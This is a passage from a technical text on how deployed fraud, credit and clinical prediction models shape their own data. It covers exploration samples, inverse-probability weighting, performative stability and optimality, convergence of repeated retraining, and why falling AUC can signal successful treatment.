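If a firm counts blocked payments as fraud, its fraud labels partly record the detector's own decisions. *ARMS* (Aparício, Barata and colleagues, 2020), a study from the fraud detection company Feedzai, describes an online merchant whose system had automatically refused about 14 times as many payments as there were confirmed frauds. Counting the refusals as fraud would have left about 14 of every 15 fraud labels unverified, because nobody knows how many of the refusals were correct. The researchers left the refusals out of training because using them creates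 a feedback loop, but kept them in the final test so that the results would be comparable with live use. This made the false positive rate, the share of honest payments that the system flags, artificially high.

Even the outcomes that firms do learn come from sources with different delays and levels of reliability. Mao and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, describe three:

| Source | Typical delay | Reliability |
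|---|---|---|
| Automatic refusal | Almost none | Doubtful, though a customer can appeal |
| Investigator's decision | Minutes to hours | High, though partly subjective |
| Chargeback | Weeks or months | Merchants usually treat it as fraud |

Investigators also see a very unrepresentative selection of cases. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) found that, in data from the payment company Worldline, 0.13% of all cards were fraudulent, compared with 61.9% of those scoring above 0.99. The fraud rate among investigated cards therefore depends heavily on the scores of the cards investigators choose.

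A change in the share of fraud found by investigators rather than through chargebacks can look like drift. Suppose a detector fails to block 1,000 frauds a month. Investigators find 200 at once, and half of the other 800 lead to chargebacks by the end of the month, so the firm has recorded 600. If it hires more investigators and they find 400, the month-end total rises to 700, although the amount of fraud has not changed. The firm can avoid this by waiting for the chargebacks to arrive before it counts. Manapat allows 60 days for this.

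### The Feedzai experiments

Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, measured the harm from adaptation and from false fraud labels. They used more than 500,000 online account applications, collected over eight months at a large retail bank. About 1% were fraudulent, so a model that approved everyone would be almost 99% accurate. They therefore measured the share of frauds a model caught when set to flag 5% of honest applicants, the limit banks usually require. They also compared false positive rates between groups of applicants.

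One experiment simulated fraudsters who adapt. The researchers assigned applications to two artificial groups of equal size and fraud rate, and added two artificial features that made fraud easier to detect in one group. They trained 50 models on the first six months. In the last two months, the added features became useless, as if fraudsters in that group had learned to disguise them.

The models that looked best before the change caught less fraud than expected after it and treated the two groups less equally. They also did worse than models that had never had the extra features, because they had relied on those features and neglected useful patterns in the real data.

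The experiment used real applications, but the groups, the two features and the adaptation were synthetic. The researchers note that a different shift could have done more or less damage. The result therefore shows how adaptation can harm a model, but it isn't evidence that the bank's fraudsters adapted.

The other experiment simulated a bank that counts every blocked application as fraud. The researchers trained a model on three months of data, used the fourth to set the blocking threshold, and tested the model on the fifth. They ran four rounds in all, moving the data forward by a month each time. From the second round on, the fraud labels for training and for setting the threshold included everyone whom earlier models had flagged, even honest applicants. The test used the true outcomes, which a real bank would not have for blocked applicants.

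The bank's own figures would have shown a false positive rate of 5% in every round. The true rate was much higher and roughly tripled between the first round and the last. It rose from 8% in the first round to 30% in the last for the group labelled "Old". The paper gives 15% in both rounds for the group labelled "Young", which contradicts the threefold rise and is probably a misprint.

An invented example shows how the bank's figure can stay at 5% while the true rate rises. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 applicants are fraudsters, and the model flags 500 of them along with 4,950 of the 99,000 honest applicants, or 5%. The bank records 5,950 frauds, made up of the 5,450 applicants the model flagged and the 500 fraudsters it missed, who were discovered later. Of these recorded frauds, 83% are honest applicants. The recorded fraud rate is six times the true one, which could look like a surge in fraud.

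The next model learns to flag people who resemble the 4,950 honest applicants the bank mistook for fraudsters, and the bank counts those flags as correct. When the bank again sets the threshold to flag 5% of honest applicants, it measures that share only among the 94,050 it still considers honest, so the model flags about 4,700 of them. If the model also flags 90% of the 4,950, it flags about 9,160 honest applicants in total, or 9.3% of all 99,000.

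Pombal and colleagues set a separate threshold for each group so that the false positive rates matched in the bank's data, but the gap between the groups' true rates still tended to widen as errors accumulated. Dropping the oldest data, a common industry practice, seemed to bring the rates in the bank's data and the true rates closer together but made the groups less equal.

This experiment used real applications but simulated the cycle of blocking and retraining. It also left out corrections, such as the customer appeals Mao and colleagues mention, that would remove some false labels. Careless retraining could therefore plausibly cause a threefold rise, but the figure is not an estimate for banks in general.

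### Letting some blocked payments through

A firm can learn the true status of some blocked payments by letting through a small random share of them, called an exploration sample. Suppose a detector would block 20,000 payments in a month. The firm lets 1,000 of them through at random, and 300 prove to be fraudulent. Each sampled payment represents 20, so an estimated 300 × 20 = 6,000 of the payments are fraudulent and the other 14,000 are legitimate. The margin of error from sampling is about 570 payments either way, at 95% confidence.

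This method is called inverse-probability weighting. The general formula is

estimated frauds = Σ y_i / p_i

where the sum runs over the payments the firm let through, y_i is 1 for a fraud and 0 otherwise, and p_i is the probability that the firm would let payment i through. A payment that the detector approves in the usual way has a probability of 1 and counts once.

If 1,500 of the approved payments also turn out to be fraudulent, there are about 7,500 frauds in total, and the detector catches 80% of them. In a business with 7.5 million payments a month, the fraud rate is then one in 1,000, the same rate that Stripe's *How we built it* gives. Without the sample, the firm would calculate 2.9 per 1,000 if it counted every blocked payment as fraud, or 0.2 per 1,000 if it ignored them all.

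Manapat describes this approach at Stripe, starting with a 5% sample. Retraining uses the same weights, so each sampled payment counts 20 times. A single sample can be used to evaluate any number of new models, whereas an A/B test compares only the models in the test.

Stripe then varied the probability with the score, letting through many payments just above the cut-off and almost none with the highest scores. This reduces the cost, because high-scoring payments are usually fraudulent and tell the firm little that is new. Suppose half of the 20,000 payments have moderate scores and a 12% fraud rate, and the other half have high scores and a 48% fraud rate:

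| Payments that the detector would block | Chance of release | Released | Frauds | Weight | Estimated frauds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 with moderate scores | 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 120 | 10 | 1,200 |
| 10,000 with high scores | 1 in 100 | 100 | 48 | 100 | 4,800 |

The estimate is still 6,000, but 168 frauds get through instead of 300. Without the weights, the firm would see a fraud rate of 15% in its sample and estimate about 3,100. But most of the estimate now depends on 48 cases, so the margin of error grows to about 1,000. At Stripe, a payment with a one-in-10,000 chance of release had a weight of 10,000, and the company's estimates jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the 90-day window.

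If a fraudster tries a card ten times and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of release, the chance that at least one gets through is 40%. The attempts also aren't independent evidence. Manapat recommends making one random decision for the whole checkout session.

*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) makes a similar proposal for insurance, where insurers investigate only some claims. It recommends usually choosing the most suspicious claims but giving every claim some chance of investigation, so that the insurer can also learn about new types of fraud.

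### Separating the causes over time

The firm can repeat the estimate every month and compare it with fraud in a channel that the detector does not score, such as telephone orders. These invented figures assume that the firm releases one in 20 of the payments it would block:

| What happened | Frauds among approved payments | Frauds in the exploration sample | Estimated total frauds | Share caught | Frauds per 1,000 telephone orders |
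|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,500 | 300 of 1,000 | 7,500 | 80% | 1 |
| Outside crime wave | 3,000 | 600 of 1,300 | 15,000 | 80% | 2 |
| Fraudsters adapt | 3,000 | 225 of 925 | 7,500 | 60% | 1 |
| Honest customers change habits | 1,500 | 300 of 1,500 | 7,500 | 80% | 1 |

An outside crime wave and adaptation produce the same number of frauds among approved payments, but the sample distinguishes them. The fall from 300 to 225 frauds is nearly four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A fall to 280 easily could be.

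In the last row, the detector still catches 80% of frauds, but it blocks 24,000 honest payments instead of 14,000. A model retrained on its own blocked payments could produce the same pattern, as in the Feedzai experiment. A frozen copy of the original detector helps identify the cause, because its false positives will also rise if honest customers have changed but not if retraining is responsible.

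The telephone channel is also an imperfect comparison, because fraudsters who can't beat the detector may switch to telephone orders, which would raise the fraud rate there and look like a general rise in fraud. In that case, the estimated total fraud in the scored channel should fall. Fraudsters may also have developed a new method elsewhere that happens to defeat the detector, so a fall in the share of fraud caught doesn't prove that they adapted to it. If the new method is also common in telephone orders, where there is no detector to evade, it more likely originated elsewhere.

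Stronger evidence would need an experiment like Instagram's. A merchant could randomly choose which suspicious orders to refuse openly and which to accept and then cancel before delivery. If fraudsters changed their methods only after open refusals, they would be responding to the detector. CheckerBoard detection, described earlier, is unlikely to help because fraud is usually too rare for the method to find a feedback loop.

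### The cost of an exploration sample

Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports £343.5 million of losses from unauthorised payments in the first half of 2026, across 1.64 million cases, or about £209 each. At that average, the 300 frauds in the equal-chance sample would cost about £63,000 a month, and the 168 in the unequal one about £35,000. The equal-chance sample would also add a fifth to the 1,500 frauds that already get through, but it would let 700 honest customers make payments that the detector would have refused.

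Tax and colleagues describe control groups of always-approved payments as a common solution in online commerce, but with a high cost. Tocker (2022), writing from Meta in *Virtual Control Group*, adds that product or regulatory constraints often rule them out.

Having investigators label cases avoids the losses from letting fraud through, but it leaves fewer checks for alerts. Worldline's investigators could check 100 cards a day, and Carcillo and colleagues found that using five of those checks for random cases significantly lowered the share of alerts that proved fraudulent. With fraud in only 0.2% of transactions, five random checks a day would find one fraud about every 100 days. Sampling blocked payments would find far more, since 30% of them are fraudulent in the example above.

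Tocker proposes a purely statistical substitute, similar to lenders' reject inference. The firm fits a fraud model to approved payments, then matches each blocked payment with the ten approved ones that have the closest predicted risk. It uses the fraud rate among the matches as the estimate for the blocked payments. In tests on public card data with simulated blocking rules, the method's average error was 3.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for inverse-probability weighting.

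Weighting did badly because the simulated rules blocked every payment above a certain score. Payments like the blocked ones had almost no chance of approval, and Tocker had to estimate the approval probabilities. In an exploration sample, the firm sets these probabilities, so it knows them exactly. Matching also depends on approved payments being good stand-ins for blocked ones, which is doubtful if a new fraud method appears only among the blocked payments.

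### An outside shift in official figures

UK losses from authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals trick victims into sending money themselves, rose by 22% to £316 million between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. Losses from unauthorised payments fell by 2% over the same period. Business Quarter reports both figures, which come from the trade body UK Finance. Computer Weekly's *UK Finance ‘shocked but not surprised’ by rise in fraud* (2026) reports UK Finance's finding that two-thirds of authorised push payment scams begin on technology platforms.

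For any one bank, this is largely exogenous drift, because a single detector could hardly change the national total. If a bank's losses from these scams rose by 30%, the national rise would account for all but about eight points. But the banks as a group may have caused part of the shift. If their detectors have made stolen cards harder to use, criminals have more reason to trick customers into paying, though national totals can't be used to test whether this contributed.

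The number of cases and the amount lost can also change at different rates or in opposite directions. UK unauthorised cases fell by 17% while losses fell by only 2%, so the average loss rose by about 18%. In Cyprus, the value of fraud rose by 16% in the second half of 2025 while the number of cases fell by 5%, according to central bank figures in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus payment fraud losses rise to €3.7m* (2026). A bank that measures its detector by the number of frauds missed could see an improvement while its losses grow.

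An outside benchmark also needs to measure the same kind of fraud as the detector. *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) reports more than 220,000 cases in the UK's National Fraud Database for the first half of 2026, a record for that half of the year, driven by account takeover and identity fraud. A bank that used this total to judge a card payment detector would expect fraud to rise, even though UK Finance recorded fewer unauthorised payments in the same six months.

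## Why retraining on self-caused drift is repeated risk minimization

The usual response to a loss of accuracy is to refit the model on recent data and deploy the new version. If the model caused some of the drift, the recent data depend on which version was deployed at the time. Each refit then corrects for the previous version's effects and has effects of its own.

Suppose a lender uses one version of its model, θ_now, for a year and then fits the next version to that year's loans. Those loans follow the distribution D(θ_now), so the refit is

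θ_next = argmin_θ L(θ, D(θ_now))

As before, L(θ, D) is the average loss of model θ on data with distribution D, and "argmin" means the value of θ that minimizes this loss. When the lender deploys θ_next, the data change to D(θ_next), and the next refit uses those data. Perdomo and colleagues call this procedure repeated risk minimization, because statisticians call expected loss "risk". A lender that retrains on a fixed schedule follows this procedure even if no one there suspects feedback.

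Real retraining matches the formula only roughly. The training data may cover loans made under several versions of the model, and outcomes that take a year to arrive may come from a version the lender has already replaced. D(θ) also describes the recorded data, which can be wrong. If a bank records every blocked application as fraud, as in the Feedzai experiment, each refit learns the false labels too.

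### Stable and optimal models

The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = L(θ, D(θ))

A performatively stable model, θ_PS, already fits its own data best, so retraining leaves it unchanged:

θ_PS = argmin_θ L(θ, D(θ_PS))

A performatively optimal model, θ_PO, has the lowest performative risk of all models:

θ_PO = argmin_θ L(θ, D(θ))

A lender can test a deployed model for stability by comparing it with other candidates on the data that appeared while that model was in use, but testing it for optimality would require judging each candidate on the data that candidate would have produced. Kehrenberg and colleagues therefore say that one can check stability from a single model but must consider every possible model to confirm an optimum.

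### A worked example

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the two definitions with a biased coin, which also works as a small lending problem. There are two groups of borrowers, a riskier one with X = 1 and a safer one with X = −1. The chance of default is

1/2 + μX + εθX

and the model predicts 1/2 + θX. The number μ is how far each group's default rate would lie from one half without any influence from the model, and ε is the strength of the self-fulfilling effect. Let both be 0.2. The resulting default rates are far too high for a real lender, but they keep the arithmetic short.

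If the model treats everyone alike (θ = 0), 70% of the riskier group and 30% of the safer group default. The best fit to data produced under θ is always μ + εθ, so each refit gives θ_next = 0.2 + 0.2 × θ_now:

| Refit | θ | Predicted default rate, riskier group | Actual rate once this model is in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 50% | 70% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 70% | 74% |
| 2 | 0.24 | 74% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 0.248 | 74.8% | 74.96% |
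| Limit | 0.25 | 75% | 75% |

Each update is a fifth the size of the previous one, so the model approaches the stable value, μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. The optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.333. The loss there is 0.1833, compared with 0.1875 at the stable value.

The optimal model has lower expected squared error even though its predictions are less well calibrated. This error is the sum of p(1 − p), where p is the actual default rate, and the squared gap between the prediction and p. The first term measures how unpredictable the outcomes are and is largest when p is one half.

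| | Stable model | Optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted default rate, riskier group | 75% | 83.3% |
| Actual default rate, riskier group | 75% | 76.7% |
| Loss from unpredictable outcomes | 0.1875 | 0.1789 |
| Loss from wrong predictions | 0 | 0.0044 |
| Total loss | 0.1875 | 0.1833 |

The optimal model exaggerates the risk, which pushes more of the riskier group into default and more of the safer group into repayment. Both outcomes then become easier to predict, and this reduces the prediction loss more than the exaggeration increases it. Retraining would undo this, because the best fit to the data produced at 0.333 is 0.267, the next refit gives 0.253, and further refits return the model to 0.25.

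A model with lower loss can be worse for the people concerned. In this example, the optimal model causes more defaults in the riskier group than the stable one. The same conflict appears when predictions are self-defeating, as with hospital appointments. If ε is −0.2, refits from zero give 0.2, 0.16, 0.168 and 0.1664, approaching 0.1667, while the optimal value is 0.143. The optimal model understates the risk of high-risk patients, so fewer of them get help, and 67.1% of them return, compared with 66.7% under the stable model. Self-defeating feedback also makes the updates alternate between up and down, which steady outside change would not do.

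### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if feedback is weak enough. Their condition uses three numbers:

- **Sensitivity, ε.** If the parameters of two models differ by a distance d, the data that the models produce differ by at most ε × d. The measure of difference between datasets is the earth mover's distance, the average distance that cases have to move to turn one distribution into the other.
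- **Smoothness, β.** If a case moves by a distance d, the slope of the loss changes by at most β × d. The same limit applies when the parameters move. This β is not the feedback strength for which earlier sections used the letter.
- **Strong convexity, γ.** The loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ everywhere, like the inside of a bowl. If a change in the data tilts the bowl by a slope of s, its lowest point moves by at most s/γ.

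Retraining converges if ε < γ/β. If two models' parameters differ by one unit, their data differ by at most ε, so the slopes of the loss differ by at most βε, and the refitted models differ by at most βε/γ. When this ratio is below one, each refit brings the models closer together, and repeated refitting brings them to a single point. In the coin example, only the outcomes move, β and γ are both 2, and the ratio is 0.2, which is exactly the factor by which the updates shrank.

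The ratio also limits how long convergence can take. According to the theorem, getting a lender's model 1,000 times closer to the stable one takes at most about 14 refits if the ratio is 0.5, but the limit rises to about 69 at 0.9 and 690 at 0.99. A lender that refits once a year could therefore need decades to get that close, and outside conditions will change in that time.

The theorem assumes unlimited data in every round. Perdomo and colleagues also prove a finite-sample version, in which the model ends up close to the stable point instead of exactly on it. But the number of cases required grows exponentially with the number of features, so a lender with dozens of features can't use this version to choose a sample size.

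### When it does not settle

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is missing.

The simplest failure involves a threshold. Suppose a clinic predicts a single readmission rate for a group of patients. If the prediction is at least one half, every patient gets an appointment and nobody is readmitted. If it is lower, nobody gets an appointment and everyone is readmitted. A clinic that starts with a prediction of 1 sees no readmissions and refits to 0. It then sees every patient readmitted and refits to 1, and the cycle repeats forever. Each prediction in the cycle has a squared error of 1, the maximum possible. No model is stable, although a constant prediction of one half is optimal, with an error of 0.25.

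Thresholds are common, and they can break the sensitivity condition. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites research on Wisconsin public schools, where a student's chance of graduating jumps at the predicted probability below which schools step in. A tiny change in the model can move a student across that cutoff and change their chance of graduating by a large amount.

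Retraining can also fail when the loss does not curve. Perdomo and colleagues give an example where the loss is linear in θ, so the best fit always lies at one end of the allowed range. From any starting point except zero, retraining moves θ back and forth between 1 and −1, however weak the feedback is.

Feedback that is too strong causes the third kind of failure. In Hardt's formula from earlier sections, each new prediction equals s plus b times the previous one, where s is the part of the outcome that no model affects and b is the strength of the feedback. If s is 9% and b is 1.5, successive refits starting from a prediction of zero give 9%, 22.5%, 42.75% and 73.1%, and the next would exceed 100%.

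Other methods might find a stable model where simple retraining does not. But Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, proved that once βε/γ is slightly above one, finding even an approximately stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game where no player gains by changing only their own. Computer scientists know of no efficient method for that problem. The result holds even for a squared loss and data that shift linearly with the parameters. It is a worst-case result for models with many parameters, so a particular lender's problem could still be easy.

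### Ways to make retraining settle

One remedy is to refit on the whole history instead of only the latest data. In the clinic example, the prediction then equals the average of all past outcomes. The sequence is 1, 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7, and so on, which approaches the optimal value of one half. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) also reports, from theory and experiments, that retraining on data from earlier versions of the model converges better than retraining on the latest data alone. But old data slow the response to outside change. A lender that pools ten years of loans will underestimate defaults for a long time after a recession begins.

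Another remedy is for the lender to refit on the whole history for T rounds and then pick one of the T versions at random for each case. Farina and Perdomo proved that this mixture is approximately stable, whatever the form of the feedback, meaning that no single model would have done noticeably better on the data the mixture produces. The remaining gap shrinks roughly as log(T)/T for a strongly convex loss. The guarantee also covers thresholds. But applicants with identical records could get different predictions, which may be hard to defend or even illegal in lending.

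The loss still has to be convex. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) gives an example with a non-convex loss in which every possible mixture falls short of stability by at least 1/4. This limits how far the result applies to neural networks, whose loss is generally not convex in the parameters.

A third remedy is to penalize large predictions. Hardt shows that with a penalty of size δ, each refit gives (s + b × the previous prediction)/(1 + δ). For positive b, the predictions converge when b is below 1 + δ. In the example with s at 9% and b at 1.5, a penalty of 1 makes them settle at 18%. The actual default rate at that prediction is 9% + 1.5 × 18% = 36%, so the loop stops only because the model understates the risk by half. Hardt describes a way to correct for the penalty afterwards, but here the corrected value is −18%, which is impossible for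 a default rate. Anagnostides and colleagues also warn that extra penalties can remove the meaningful stable models.

### How good the stable model is

Perdomo and colleagues also proved that stable and optimal models cannot be far apart if feedback is weak:

distance between θ_PS and θ_PO ≤ 2Kε/γ

where K is the most by which the loss can change when a case moves by one unit. In the coin example, if θ stays between 0 and 0.5 so that every prediction is a valid probability, K is 1 and the bound is 0.2. The real distance is 0.083. The bound is correct but loose, since it covers 40% of the allowed range.

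*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a problem in which retraining converges to the worst possible model. In a version with simple numbers, the outcome is z = 0.6θ and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. Each refit multiplies θ by 0.6, so the model converges to zero. But the performative risk is −0.1θ², which is highest at zero and falls as θ moves away in either direction. If θ can range from −10 to 10, the stable model's loss is 10 units above the lowest possible loss. The loss function is artificial, so the example doesn't predict what will happen in practice, but it shows that convergence is not evidence that a model is good.

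A stable model can also rank people wrongly. Hardt shows that if feedback strength differs between cases, the prediction for each case settles at s/(1 − b), where s is its underlying risk and b is its feedback strength. Suppose borrower A has an underlying risk of 10% and feedback of 0.5, perhaps because A would struggle to pay a higher price, while borrower B has an underlying risk of 12% and feedback of 0.2. Repeated retraining settles on 20% for A and 15% for B. Both predictions are accurate, but B would be the riskier borrower if no model were in use. If b is the same for everyone, the order stays correct. Hardt gives the example of a platform where display position accounts for 90% of clicks and quality for 10%, and expects that suitably controlled retraining would eventually rank by quality.

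### Simulations with credit data

Perdomo and colleagues simulated retraining with real records of 18,357 borrowers, about 45% of whom had defaulted. The lender used penalized logistic regression. Applicants could game three of the ten features: their use of credit lines, the number of open credit lines and the number of property loans. After each model release, every applicant moved each of these features by ε times its weight in the model, in the direction that lowered their predicted risk. These changes did not affect whether they repaid.

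Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to converge when it was large. In a version with two features, the model settled close to the optimum under weak feedback but oscillated under strong feedback. The theorem's condition held only for the smallest ε tested, 0.01, so its limit appears cautious. Repeated gradient descent, which only nudges the old model towards the new data each round, followed a similar pattern but converged more slowly.

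Neural networks need a different argument because their loss is not convex in the parameters. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) start from the observation that people respond to a model's predictions, not its parameters. Squared error is convex in the predictions, even for a neural network. If slight changes in the predictions cause only slight changes in the data, retraining brings the network's predictions close to those of a unique stable model. How close depends on how well the network can approximate the true relation. This result requires a stricter measure of change in the data than the earth mover's distance, with which the researchers found a case where retraining alternates between two models forever.

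They tested this on the same credit data with a small two-layer network. The simulated lender rejected an applicant with probability f + δ, where f is the network's prediction, restricted to values between 0 and 1 − δ. Rejected applicants returned with their easily altered features replaced by those of another person chosen at random. The theory guarantees convergence for networks if δ is above about 0.67. The runs at δ = 0.7 and 0.9 converged as expected, and the theory doesn't cover the runs at 0.1 and 0.4. The researchers interpret the stable network as relying less on features people can easily alter.

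The convergence guarantee is narrow, however, and mostly covers situations where the model has little influence on what happens. At a δ of 0.9, for example, the lender rejects every applicant with a probability of at least 90%, and the network can raise that probability by no more than ten percentage points.

In both simulations, the researchers chose how applicants respond, so the simulations are evidence about retraining under a known response. The trials and mortgage records described earlier are better evidence of how real borrowers behave.

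### Adding outside change

In the coin example, the distribution map stays fixed, so all drift comes from the model. Now let μ, the part that no model affects, rise by 0.01 each round, as it might if a slow decline in local jobs hurt the riskier group. The next table shows the size of each update to θ, starting from zero, under four histories:

| Refit | Feedback only | Steady outside drift only | Both | Fading outside shift only |
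|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.0016 | 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.0016 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.01 | 0.0128 | 0.0003 |

When both causes are at work, the updates stop shrinking at 0.0125. The latest outside change accounts for 0.01 of this, and the loop's response to earlier outside changes accounts for the other 0.0025. The model in use is always one round behind, so its prediction for the riskier group stays 1.25 percentage points too low.

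Updates that keep shrinking by a similar factor suggest self-caused drift, for the reason shown in the first two columns. One refit on fresh data is enough after an outside change that happens once and stops, but a feedback loop needs several because each refit changes the data again.

Shrinking updates do not prove that the model is causing the drift. In the last column, the model has no effect, and an outside shift, such as households adjusting to a new tax, fades by four-fifths each round. The updates are still identical to those of the loop. Refitting on a growing history can also produce shrinking updates, since each new batch is a smaller share of the total data. Updates that do not shrink do not rule out a loop either, because a strong loop can make them grow and a threshold can make them alternate.

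Hardt's analysis of a changing environment suggests a better test, which is to retrain two models from different starting points, each only on the data it produces. If both face the same outside conditions, outside change affects them equally and cancels out in the gap between them. Each round of retraining then multiplies the gap by exactly the strength of the feedback. In the drifting example, a model that starts at 0 goes to 0.2, 0.25 and 0.27, and one that starts at 0.5 goes to 0.3, 0.27 and 0.274. The gaps are 0.5, 0.1, 0.02 and 0.004, so each is 0.2 times the one before, although neither model has settled. A lender could run this test by randomly assigning applicants to two versions of its model. As with a holdout group, the test fails if one group's predictions affect the other group's outcomes.

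### Lee and Zrnic's mixture

Lee and Zrnic studied retraining under both kinds of drift with the mixture formula introduced earlier, in which α_t is the weight of data that no model affects. Because the model influences only part of the data, retraining can tolerate stronger feedback. The condition becomes

ε < γ / ((1 − α_min) · β)

where α_min is the smallest outside weight in any round. If βε/γ is 1.5, the original condition fails. If at least 40% of the data always come from outside the model's influence, the ratio falls to 0.9 and the new condition holds.

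What retraining reaches is now a moving target, since the stable model changes from round to round. Lee and Zrnic therefore measure stability regret, which adds up over all rounds the difference between the performative risk of the model in use and that of the round's stable model. For repeated risk minimization they prove

stability regret ≤ M/(1 − c) × (distance at the start + total distance that the stable model moves)

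Here c is the ratio (1 − α_min)βε/γ, and M is how steeply the performative risk can change with the parameters. The second term in the brackets, called the path length, measures outside drift. If the world is steady, the regret stays below a fixed limit however long the lender retrains. If the stable model moves by a constant amount each round, the limit grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

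The two causes combine through the factor 1/(1 − c), which is 2 when c is 0.5 and 10 when c is 0.9. The same outside change can therefore do much more damage when feedback is strong. If a lender's model does poorly after every recession, the cause may be feedback as well as an unstable economy.

Lee and Zrnic also bound the regret relative to each round's optimal model, for a method that tries two slightly different models in every round. The next section covers this family of methods, which aim at the optimum. The bound grows with the square root of the number of rounds, multiplied by the number of parameters and by one plus the distance that the optimal model moves. It requires the performative risk to be convex, which is easier to satisfy when the outside weight is large.

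One experiment used credit records of 30,000 people, with 16 features and whether each person had defaulted on a credit card payment. It simulated a population that altered its changeable features to get a better score, mixed with a second population that did not respond to the model. In one version, the second population's average features moved to random new values each round, and in the other they stayed the same. The outside weight either stayed at 1 or declined over time at one of several speeds.

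The two versions gave opposite results. When the outside population jumped around, regret was lowest if its weight declined quickly. When it stayed still, regret was lowest if its weight remained at 1, because retraining then had a fixed target. The amount of data outside the model's influence is therefore a poor guide to how well retraining will work, and whether that data is changing matters more.

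This regret compares a model only with the stable one, so a model with low regret can still be inaccurate. The mixture also adds outside data without changing the response to the model, so it cannot represent a recession that makes the lender's own high prices more harmful. In that case, the split between causes depends on the order of comparison.

### Why quiet monitors do not rule out feedback

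A model can still influence outcomes after retraining has made it stable and the drift has stopped. In the coin example, the stable model predicts each year that 75% of the riskier group will default, and 75% do. Calibration is perfect, the loss stays at 0.1875, the mix of borrowers is constant and each refit returns the same parameters, so a detector such as DDM or ADWIN would detect no drift. Yet only 70% of the group would default under a model that treated everyone alike, so the model accounts for five of the 75 percentage points.

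An operator who starts monitoring after the loop has settled won't see it form. Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where people hear their own ideas repeated and get no evidence about how those ideas would fare outside. The loan records match the model's predictions partly because the model helped produce them. Similarly, in Manso's work on credit ratings, either a high or a low rating can prove accurate for the same firm.

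A feedback loop that has settled still amplifies outside shocks. If defaults rise after a shock, an operator who finds the outside event might attribute the whole rise to it, even though the loop caused part of the increase.

The noise method described earlier can still reveal the model's influence. Withdrawing the model would also reveal it, but less conveniently. The riskier group's default rate would fall from 75% to 70%, and monitors that had detected no drift for years would report a sudden drift.

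## Choosing a response once the cause is known

The table matches each possible finding to a response.

| Finding | Response | Why it fits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions outside the model changed | Retrain on recent cases | The new data describe the new conditions | Waiting for outcomes; an update can bring new errors |
| The records changed or contain false outcomes | Repair the records, then measure again | A refit would learn the fault | Staff time; some outcomes are lost for good |
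| Refusals hide outcomes | Keep an exploration sample | Only released cases show how refused cases turn out | Losses, and possible harm to the people released |
| Action on the score prevents the event | Keep the forecast of untreated risk, and adjust who gets treatment if necessary | A refit would mistake treated patients for safe ones | Detailed treatment records or a holdout group |
| Action on the score causes the event | Change the decision, for example by capping the price | A higher forecast would justify a still higher price | Lost revenue |
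| People alter their features to suit the model | Model their reactions | A refit on gamed data invites new gaming | Experiments, and some accuracy when nobody reacts |
| The model does net harm that a new decision rule cannot fix | Withdraw it | The harm comes from using the model at all | Any benefit ends at once, while debts and other effects linger |
| The cause is uncertain | Keep the current model and test the next change on a random group | A wrong guess then affects fewer people | Delay, and a less accurate model for some |

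Several rows can apply at once. Repairs to the records, such as the filter for incidents that police discover themselves, come first because every other estimate depends on the records. The lender whose noise test traced 0.8 points of a six-point rise in defaults to its new model has reason to reconsider its prices, and also to retrain because of the other 5.2 points.

Retraining often works when the cause lies outside the model. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* trained a model of emergency admissions on data from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on the following six years. Without retraining, its average AUC was 0.875. AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that the model scores a patient who is admitted higher than one who is not, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing. Retraining every six months raised the average to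 0.893, and retraining every three months did no better, at 0.892. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) agree that clinical models need updates when their data become outdated, but warn that updates may bring new risks. The risk is greatest when the model has changed patients' outcomes.

### When lower accuracy means success

Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a 40% risk of death and half have a 20% risk. A model that correctly identifies the two groups has an AUC of 0.62. Doctors then give the high-risk group a treatment that halves its risk. Both groups now have a 20% risk, so the AUC falls to 0.50, even though the treatment saves 20 of every 100 high-risk patients.

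If doctors instead give up on the high-risk group and its death rate rises to 60%, the AUC climbs to 0.71. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* studies such cases, in which a model stays accurate while its use does harm. It finds that a drop in a model's ability to tell patients apart after deployment may indicate a benefit.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* simulated the misleading fall using a published hospital model. The researchers took untreated patients whom the model had flagged, marked some as treated, and changed some of their bad outcomes to good ones. AUC dropped significantly as the simulated treatment became more frequent and more effective, although the model's true performance did not change. The paper warns that a hospital could respond to such a drop by updating or abandoning an effective model.

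Boeken and colleagues therefore propose training a model that serves as an alarm to estimate a different quantity, E[Y | X, do(D = 0)], which is the average outcome for patients with features X if the system were not in use. A patient with a 40% risk before treatment keeps a score of 40%, even if treatment brings the recorded rate down to 20%. Estimating this requires either a holdout group or records of who received treatment and why.

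### What happens when hospitals retrain on treated patients

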